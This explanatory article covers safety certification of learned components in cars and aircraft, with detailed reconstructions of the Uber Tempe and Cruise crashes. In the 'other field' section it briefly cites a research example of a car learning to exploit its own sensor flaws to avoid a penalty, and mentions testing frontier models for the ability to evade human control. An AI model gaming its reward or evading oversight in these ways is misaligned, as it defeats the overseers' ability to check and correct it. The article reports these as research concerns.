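# Machine learning assurance in cars and aircraft, and its separation from AI alignment

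## Safety certification before machine learning, and why learned components do not fit it

Machine learning assurance is the engineering work of building justified confidence that a learned component meets its safety requirements. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote, such as the part of a car that detects pedestrians in camera images. Since about 2018, standards bodies, regulators and universities have published methods for this work. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 apply to road vehicles, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) "learning assurance" applies to aviation, and AMLAS, from the University of York, applies to any industry. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes such methods as extensions of well-established safety engineering. They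 are hard to follow without knowing the engineering they extend.

### A braking function with no learning in it

A car can be designed to brake by itself when somebody stands in its path. In the simplest design, a radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a few lines of code compare it with the distance the car needs to stop. At speed v and deceleration a, the stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 12 metres at 50 km/h and 8 m/s², ignoring any delay in the brakes. The decision to brake has three conditions, which must all be true: the radar passes its self-check, the object is nearer than the stopping distance, and the driver is not already braking.

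A carmaker would develop this braking function under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means protection against harm from faults, meaning hardware that breaks or software that departs from its specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the process. Engineers first identify hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. The braking function has at least two: the car may fail to brake for a person, or it may brake hard when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind. Engineers give each hazard a safety goal and an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The requirements they derive from the goal have the same level, which determines how rigorous the engineers must be. At ASIL C, for example, the standard highly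 recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends an independent parallel channel.

Aircraft engineers take much the same steps under three documents. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods such as fault trees, which trace a hazard back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. DO-178C covers the software. EASA accepts it as a way to comply with the rules in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, if the applicant satisfies every objective for the software's level.

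The levels are tied to a numerical limit on the probability of failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers cannot establish the figure through flight testing. For hardware, they calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the redundancy between them.

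Software has no failure rate of that kind, because it does not wear out. It fails whenever an input triggers a mistake in it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) states that the statistical quality methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. Nor can anyone test every input to a complex program. The FAA therefore relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible failure, the more of this work developers must do. For each Design Assurance Level (DAL), the table shows the FAA's probability, the number of DO-178C objectives as counted by Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, and the code coverage listed in Rapita's *DO-178C Guidance*.

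| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Probability per flight hour, order of | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | Each condition in each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | Each statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ or less (reference only) | 26 | None; tests cover requirements |
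| E | No safety effect | No limit | 0 | None |

Much of that work consists of traceability and coverage. Traceability means that every requirement is linked to the code that implements it, and every line of code is linked to a requirement. For example, the requirement "The function shall command full braking when an object is nearer than the stopping distance" is linked to the code that compares the two distances. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that this ensures each line is there for a reason and no requirement goes unaddressed. If a line has no requirement, either the line is unnecessary or somebody forgot to write the requirement down.

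Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and check the tests' coverage by recording which parts of the code they exercised. One test in which the car brakes runs every statement in the braking function, but covering both outcomes of the decision takes a second test in which the car does not brake. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where the tests must show that each condition by itself can change the outcome. The three conditions here need four tests: one with all of them true, and one for each condition with only that condition false. Twenty conditions joined in the same way need 21 tests, although they have more than a million possible combinations. For cars, NASA lists ASIL D among the grades that call for MC/DC. The purpose of measuring coverage is to find code that none of the requirements-based tests has run, because that code may do something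 no requirement calls for.

All of this shows that the software does what its requirements state. It does not show that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that its foundations lie outside it, in a separate safety process and in the system requirements. If no requirement mentions people whom the radar fails to pick up, the braking code can meet every objective and still hit them. (Car engineers later gave such shortfalls the name functional insufficiency.)

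Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument because DO-178C lists objectives but largely leaves out the reasoning that connects them to safety. A safety case states that reasoning explicitly. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A common definition adds that the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, but Holloway and Graydon sensibly omit those words because a safety case without these qualities is still a safety case. For the braking function, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time for people on city streets. Lower claims about the radar, the code and the brakes would support it, and test results and analyses would support those claims.

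The phrase "on city streets" limits that claim to part of the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to work. These conditions include the roads, weather, speeds and, for aircraft, airspace. A case that holds for dry streets at 50 km/h does not show that the system is safe on an icy motorway.

### The same function with a neural network

Suppose the car should now brake for people but ignore a drifting carton. Distance alone cannot distinguish the two, so the engineers replace the radar rule with a camera and a neural network. The network takes the image as a long list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score. The car brakes if the score is above some threshold. A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over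 many labelled images until the scores agree with the labels.

Using a learned component changes neither the hazards nor the top-level requirement. "Identify pedestrians" is a good requirement, and Salay and colleagues easily trace it to the harm it should prevent. The difficulty comes at the next level down, where an engineer would specify what a pedestrian looks like. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, find the same problem with runways, because no text or model can define every way a runway may appear under different light, weather and sensor bias. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, to convey the intent they used to write in "shall" statements, "betting" that the data will complete the requirement.

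This is only partly due to the network. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. If engineers could fully specify the function, they could program it conventionally and would not need a network. Partial rules still help: a developer can, for instance, use the fact that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall to discard false detections.

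Still, a set of images is a poor specification because it is always incomplete and tends to contain few of the cases that matter most for safety, such as a wheelchair user crossing at dusk. Good performance on the training images proves little, because the model was trained to fit them. Vidot and colleagues therefore say that developers must describe the ODD as thoroughly as the function needs, and then show that the data represent it correctly and sufficiently. Whether the data do so is a statistical question about the world, which DO-178C's process of tracing requirements to code does not prepare engineers to answer.

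Learned components also fail the traceability requirement. If the radar version brakes too late, an engineer can find the comparison that is wrong, but a network that misses wheelchair users has no specific weight for wheelchairs to correct. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, regard mapping weights to functions as practically impossible and conclude that a trained model cannot meet the traceability objectives. They also considered treating the weights as a data file, a DO-178C category for files such as configuration tables that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. But the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they judge impossible for a large network.

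Coverage also fails as a check, because the network can pass with a single image. Its code is a short routine of multiplications and additions with hardly any branches, and every image goes through all of it. Even a photograph of a blank wall would give the braking network full coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. Counting neurons instead of lines of code does not help, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, since every input exercises all of them to some degree. Coverage was useful for the radar code because parts of a conventional program may run only under rare conditions. In a network, unwanted behaviour comes from the values of the weights, which counting executed lines does not test.

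The braking network is deterministic, although critics sometimes say neural networks are not. With fixed weights, it gives the same image the same score every time it runs on the same hardware. The difficulty is that nobody can say beforehand what it will do with an image slightly different from those in the test set. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, has a better case for nondeterminism in sampling-based decoding, where a fixed model picks its output partly by chance, as many language models do.

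Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 software techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual units of code and found that about 40% did not apply to a learned component. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a network. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values, carried over unchanged, though most of the highly recommended ones that carried over apply at the lower ASILs, where less is at stake. They recommended allowing learned components only as units inside a conventionally programmed architecture, assuming that they will sometimes fail, and adding protection such as a second recogniser trained on different data. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), proposed changes to the software part of the standard requirement by requirement. ISO 26262 has changed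 slowly. Its second edition dates from December 2018, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third, with updates for AI, would appear no earlier than 2027.

Dmitriev and colleagues and Vidot and colleagues both consider only frozen models, whose weights are fixed before use. A model that keeps learning changes its weights in operation, so the network in use may differ from the one engineers tested. Freezing the weights removes this problem but not the others. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI and intends to start with the learned kind.

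Dmitriev and colleagues found a way for frozen models to comply with DO-178C as it stands. They treat the trained network as a low-level requirement, the most detailed kind, from which programmers write the code. The objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D, so it does not matter that the weights are untraceable, and the developer can meet all the remaining objectives. The reasoning is sound, but it works only because Level D requires so little evidence about the inside of the software, and an automatic brake that can kill people would not qualify for that level.

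Aviation's standards bodies reached a similar conclusion in 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns", reviews the standards for airborne and ground systems against a typical machine learning project. SAE's G-34 committee wrote it jointly with a working group of EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, which published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, summarise it as concluding that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. On this reading, the existing methods still apply but need to be supplemented.

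### The other field

Alignment is the problem, and the research field, of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Salay and colleagues described a car version of it in 2017, drawing on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. In their example, a car that is penalised for driving too close to other cars might learn to exploit flaws in its own sensors so that the penalty never registers. Alignment researchers are mainly concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. A pedestrian detector has one task and a stated domain, but people use a frontier model for whatever tasks they choose, so nobody can write down its ODD, and it could do something they didn't intend in any of those tasks. McDermid and colleagues observe that developers of these models test for dangerous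 capabilities, such as evading human control or helping somebody build a bomb, largely apart from any particular application. They call this "upstream" safety, and call engineers' study of a product where it is used "downstream" safety. The two fields grew up separately, even though people in both have to vouch for learned behaviour that nobody specified, and at least one group of car engineers was reading the alignment literature by 2017.

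## The 2018 Tempe crash and ISO 21448

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's own automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

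### The last six seconds

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software combined their data to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Classifiers like this are usually learned components. The software then predicted where each object would go, using the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

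The software assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it dropped the object's tracking history. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and action |
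|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
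| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it erased the record of her sideways movement. When a classification lasted long enough for a new record to build up, it was the wrong one, and the software assigned her the goal of travelling along the lane. The car slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not in response to her.

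Uber had also set limits on braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

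By the stopping-distance formula v²/2a, a car travelling at 43 mph (about 70 km/h) needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Uber's car had about 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency. Even if it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, because the jerk limit meant that deceleration took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. The 4.4 seconds of wrong predictions did more damage than the second of withheld braking that followed.

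Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

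Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried one employee to watch the road and another to take notes. Uber then gave both tasks to one person. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. It also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency brake during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank commands from the two systems. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and detect fewer of them when a system rarely fails, which means that a more reliable driving system makes its supervisor less attentive.

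### A hazard without a fault

Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software dropped the tracking history and withheld the brakes because Uber had designed it to do so. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 deals with departures from the intended function and is based on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the intended function itself.

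Throwing away the history could be seen as a design mistake, which is a systematic fault in the terms of ISO 26262. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies can be read this way, but argues that they need different measures because cases like Tempe are possible. The software there dropped the history exactly as specified, so to find the problem somebody had to ask what that rule would do on a real street.

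ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. The first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a 54-page specification published less than ten months after the crash. ISO intended it mainly for emergency functions such as automatic braking and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Levels of driving automation run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 4, it does all the driving within its ODD and needs no human to take over.

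The full 181-page standard followed in June 2022. It extends to Level 5, clarifies how insufficiencies lead to hazards, and adds a clause on monitoring cars after customers start using them. It also names machine learning as an area where such insufficiencies matter, although detailed guidance on AI came later, in ISO/PAS 8800. *Road vehicles*, a project listing from Germany's standards body, DIN, dates the start of a revision to 14 October 2025, and ISO had it at the working-draft stage by 3 July 2026. The 2022 text remains in force until the new edition replaces it.

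### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and the four areas

A functional insufficiency can be in the specification or in performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions. ISO's example is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor with too short a range.

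Neither insufficiency causes harm until a triggering condition occurs. In ISO's example, a car on a motorway brakes hard because its emergency braking system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the poor recognition. Separating the condition from the insufficiency is useful because engineers can either improve the recognition or keep the car away from roads where the condition occurs.

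The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. ISO calls misuse direct if it can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city. Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 system.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, including what everybody in them does. The examples in the table are for an imaginary car that brakes for pedestrians.

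| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult uses a crosswalk, and tests show that the car stops | Area 2: tests show that the car reacts too late to people who cross elsewhere |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a person on stilts, but the car would stop | Area 3: nobody has considered a person carrying a mirror, and the car would not stop |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers specify the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. They then analyse the sensors, planning algorithms and foreseeable misuse to find insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. If the car's response to a condition is unacceptable, they can modify the system, restrict the function, hand control to the driver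 or take measures against misuse.

Engineers then test the changes in known scenarios. If the changes worked, those scenarios move from area 2 to area 1. Engineers search for unknown scenarios by other means, such as long road trials, and compare the results with a validation target, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Any hazardous scenario they find moves from area 3 to area 2, and the process repeats. It has to repeat because a fix can create a new insufficiency, as Uber's did when it added a one-second delay to stop false braking.

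### What the method would have caught in Tempe

The standard's concepts fit the crash well, although neither version would have applied to Uber's car. The 2019 specification was aimed at automation below Level 4, the level the NTSB thinks Uber was working towards, and the 2022 standard covers series production vehicles, not prototypes.

The specification was insufficient in at least three places. The software could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, it discarded an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and it would not brake hard if braking could only soften an impact. The classifier also had a performance insufficiency, since it never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across traffic lanes where there was no crosswalk. Darkness may have contributed, because she became visible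 on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, though lidar and radar do not depend on streetlights. ISO calls a shortfall that is dangerous only in combination with others a "multiple-point functional insufficiency". The changing classifications fit this definition, since they would have mattered much less if the software had kept her earlier positions.

A competent SOTIF analysis would probably have caught most of this. Uber expected people to cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The training staff therefore knew of the hazard, which put it in area 2 for them, but the path prediction did not properly account for it. The four areas classify scenarios by what the organisation as a whole knows, so the method depends on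 people sharing knowledge between departments.

Analysts could also have foreseen the problem of the erased history by asking what happens to the prediction whenever the class changes, an obvious question about any tracker that depends on an imperfect classifier. They did not need to predict that a person with a bicycle would alternate between three classes. Phone use by operators was foreseeable too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them.

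Analysis on paper, however, could not have predicted how the classifier would misclassify Herzberg. Only tests could have shown that, and only if somebody had thought to include a person pushing a bicycle or had happened to record one.

Uber could also have approved the car as it was on the basis of a weak analysis. ISO 21448 lists handing control to the driver among its measures, so Uber could have written that an attentive operator would deal with pedestrians in the road. The standard requires engineers to consider inattentive drivers, which should have exposed the flaw in this argument, but the developer judges whether the argument is sound. Uber had no safety division, so it is unclear who would have made that judgement or whether anyone would have acted on it.

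Uber's changes after the crash closely match the measures in the standard. Its engineers modified the system to keep the tracking history, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to brake even when a collision was unavoidable. They kept the Volvo's emergency brake switched on. Uber restricted testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, brought back the second employee and installed cameras that alert an inattentive driver in real time. Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is weak evidence of general safety, because the simulation tested the same scenario that had prompted the changes.

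### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, for a total of some 560,000 miles. This raises the question of how much reassurance that record should have given.

Suppose deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ. For a small λ this is very nearly e^(−λn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a developer has to drive until a clean record would be improbable if the rate were that high, which means until e^(−λn) falls to 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

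n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or about 275 million miles. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, made this calculation well known. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

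That only shows that a car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that the required distance can reach hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what a developer wants to prove. GlobalSpec's report on the study quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had logged in 2016 was about 1.3 million miles. On the Tempe route, 560,000 miles without a death would show with 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 500 times the human rate.

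Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that the car and the driving conditions stay the same. Developers change their software constantly, and strictly speaking each change restarts the count of miles. The test miles must also resemble the miles the car will drive in use. Half a million miles around one loop are weak evidence of safety on other roads, and they turned out to be insufficient evidence of safety even on that loop.

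Demonstrating reliability takes fewer miles if the event being counted is more frequent. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, suggested counting all crashes instead of deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, 95% confidence would then take about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep crashes from becoming fatal whether or not a human is driving.

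That works for the people inside the car, but Herzberg was outside it. Uber's records also show that ordinary crashes reveal little about this kind of death. Its cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. In two, the test car hit something, once a bent bollard and once a parked car. Crash counts are a useful early measure, but they support a claim about deaths only if automated cars have much the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and there is reason to doubt that they will.

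### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so driving more of them is an expensive way to test how a car responds to rare events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Scenario-based testing starts from the situations that matter and repeats them with variations, in simulation or on a test track. If a person steps into the road once in every 1,000 miles, 10,000 simulated crossings provide as many such encounters as ten million miles of driving. In its study, RAND had also suggested supplementing road miles with scenario tests and simulation.

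For the Tempe investigation, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crossing, with different walking speeds and angles, to find out what its disabled emergency brake would have done. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of them, since slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to get out of its path, and in the other three the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. A test with that assumption cannot reveal a classifier that fails to recognise a pedestrian, so physical tests are still necessary. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crossing on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

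Scenario results can be turned back into a rate. If scenario i occurs pᵢ times per mile and ends in a death with probability hᵢ, the total rate is

λ = Σ pᵢhᵢ + λᵤ

where the sum covers the known scenarios and λᵤ is the contribution of the unknown ones. Traffic data can provide pᵢ, and tests can estimate hᵢ. The obvious objection concerns λᵤ. Nobody can list the scenarios that nobody has thought of, so a developer could pass every test in a large catalogue and still know nothing about area 3.

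Developers can estimate how often new scenarios turn up, even though they cannot list the unknown ones. Suppose that test drivers log 1,000 surprises, one every 100 miles on average, and that 20 of these are of a kind they have seen exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. New kinds would then appear about once every 5,000 miles, and a developer could track the fall in that rate as the catalogue grew. If a trial produces nothing new, the failure-free-miles formula gives a similar bound on the rate.

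These estimates depend on someone noticing and recording the surprises. They also measure only how often unknown scenarios occur, not how deadly they are. A scenario that arises once in 100 million miles and always kills would by itself nearly match the death rate of human drivers, and a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to be reasonably sure of meeting it. The objection therefore holds for the rarest and worst scenarios, at least before release. Scenario testing reduces what developers have to prove through road miles, but they still need those miles, and most will come from cars already in use. The clause that ISO added in 2022 has developers watch for SOTIF problems in the field and resolve them, since some of area 3 will remain when the car goes on sale.

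## UL 4600, the Cruise crash and the safety case for driverless cars

In Tempe, Uber relied on a person behind the wheel to deal with whatever its software could not. A driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so its developer has to explain beforehand how the car will handle faults, surprises and crashes. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what that explanation must cover. UL Standards & Engagement publishes the standard and developed it with Edge Case Research, a safety company. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-founded Edge Case Research, was the principal author. The first edition appeared in April 2020, and the third, which added material on self-driving lorries, in March 2023.

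### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 requires the developer to produce a safety case and lists the topics it must address, which include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the validation of learned components, maintenance, and the people who interact with the car without driving it. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no test that a car must pass. Developers may use any sensors, learned components and development process. They need not follow ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 to conform, although work done under those standards can serve as evidence.

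Each topic comes with a long list of prompts, which are things to consider, such as dirt on a sensor, a passenger who leaves a door open, or a road layout that has changed since it was mapped. Some prompts are mandatory, and a developer can set aside most of the others only with a written reason. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are arguments and practices that have misled engineers. The prompts partly address the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, because a surprise that one company has met becomes an item on every other company's list, but they cannot help with a surprise that nobody has met.

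An independent assessor then checks that the case covers the prompts, that the argument is coherent and that the evidence supports it. The assessor can be an outside firm or a sufficiently separate group within the developer. Since the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, a developer could conform to it with an unambitious target, but the target would be in writing, so an assessor or regulator could object to it.

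### A claim and the number that would refute it

The following fragment of a safety case is imaginary. It concerns what a driverless car does after it has hit somebody.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car that has hit a person does not injure that person further | Claims 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 1.1 | The car detects the contact and stops | Track tests in which the car hits dummies from several angles |
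| 1.2 | The car stays where it is until its software or a remote employee has located everybody who was near it | Tests with a dummy under the chassis; a review of every part of the software that can release the brakes |
| 1.3 | A remote employee alerts the emergency services within a minute | Timed drills without warning |

The argument is that a car can do further harm by driving on, moving off again or leaving the victim without help, and that the lower claims rule out all three. An assessor should challenge this list of harms as well as the evidence. The list is incomplete, for example, if the car can stop with a wheel on somebody's leg, because staying still would then do harm too.

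UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement tied to a particular claim, and the claim is false if the measurement crosses a set threshold. For claim 1.2, the developer could count the times a car moves off by itself after any contact while a person it tracked in the previous ten seconds is unaccounted for, with a threshold of zero. Ordinary performance figures, such as the distance between interventions, can improve every month even while the claim is false.

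The indicator's main advantage over counting injuries is that it also covers incidents in which nobody is hurt. If a car nudges a shopping trolley and drives away although a pedestrian has just gone out of sight behind a van, the incident counts, and the developer has to change the car or the claim.

### Eleven seconds more, after the first mistake

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco with permits from two state agencies. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars, with nobody inside, waited at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, knocking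 her into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the partly redacted technical analysis that came with it. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. Koopman also has a stake, because he is the main author of UL 4600, which the crash might seem to vindicate, but the timings come from the investigators.

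| Seconds from the car's impact | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the car's lane |
| −4.8 | | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider that they may collide |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | | The software stops tracking her, apart from brief intervals |
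| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The car sped up by 8 mph while the woman was in its lane, because a learned component correctly predicted that she would have left the lane by the time the car arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the car was going faster than necessary when the crash happened.

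The Cruise car still had room to stop. At 18.4 mph and braking at 8 m/s², it needed about 14 feet by the stopping-distance formula, and it had 21.5. The technical analysis also found that immediate braking would have avoided contact. But the software had lost track of the woman and took half a second to respond, braking for an unidentified object that it treated as a possible person. No human driver reacts that quickly, but some would have braked two seconds earlier, when they saw the Nissan hit her.

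The pullover is harder to excuse. Cruise had designed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, a stable stop intended to reduce the chance of another crash. After a minor side impact, such as a scraped door, that would usually mean pulling out of traffic. The car pulled over because its software had misclassified a person under the car as a side impact. The car's body hid her from the lidar at the critical moment, and a mapping error contributed to the mistake. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car stopped because a wheel started to spin against her, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet.

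As in Tempe, the investigators found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency. In the imaginary safety case above, claim 1.1 barely held. Claim 1.2 failed because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Claim 1.3 also failed. A bystander called the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did, although remote staff in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving.

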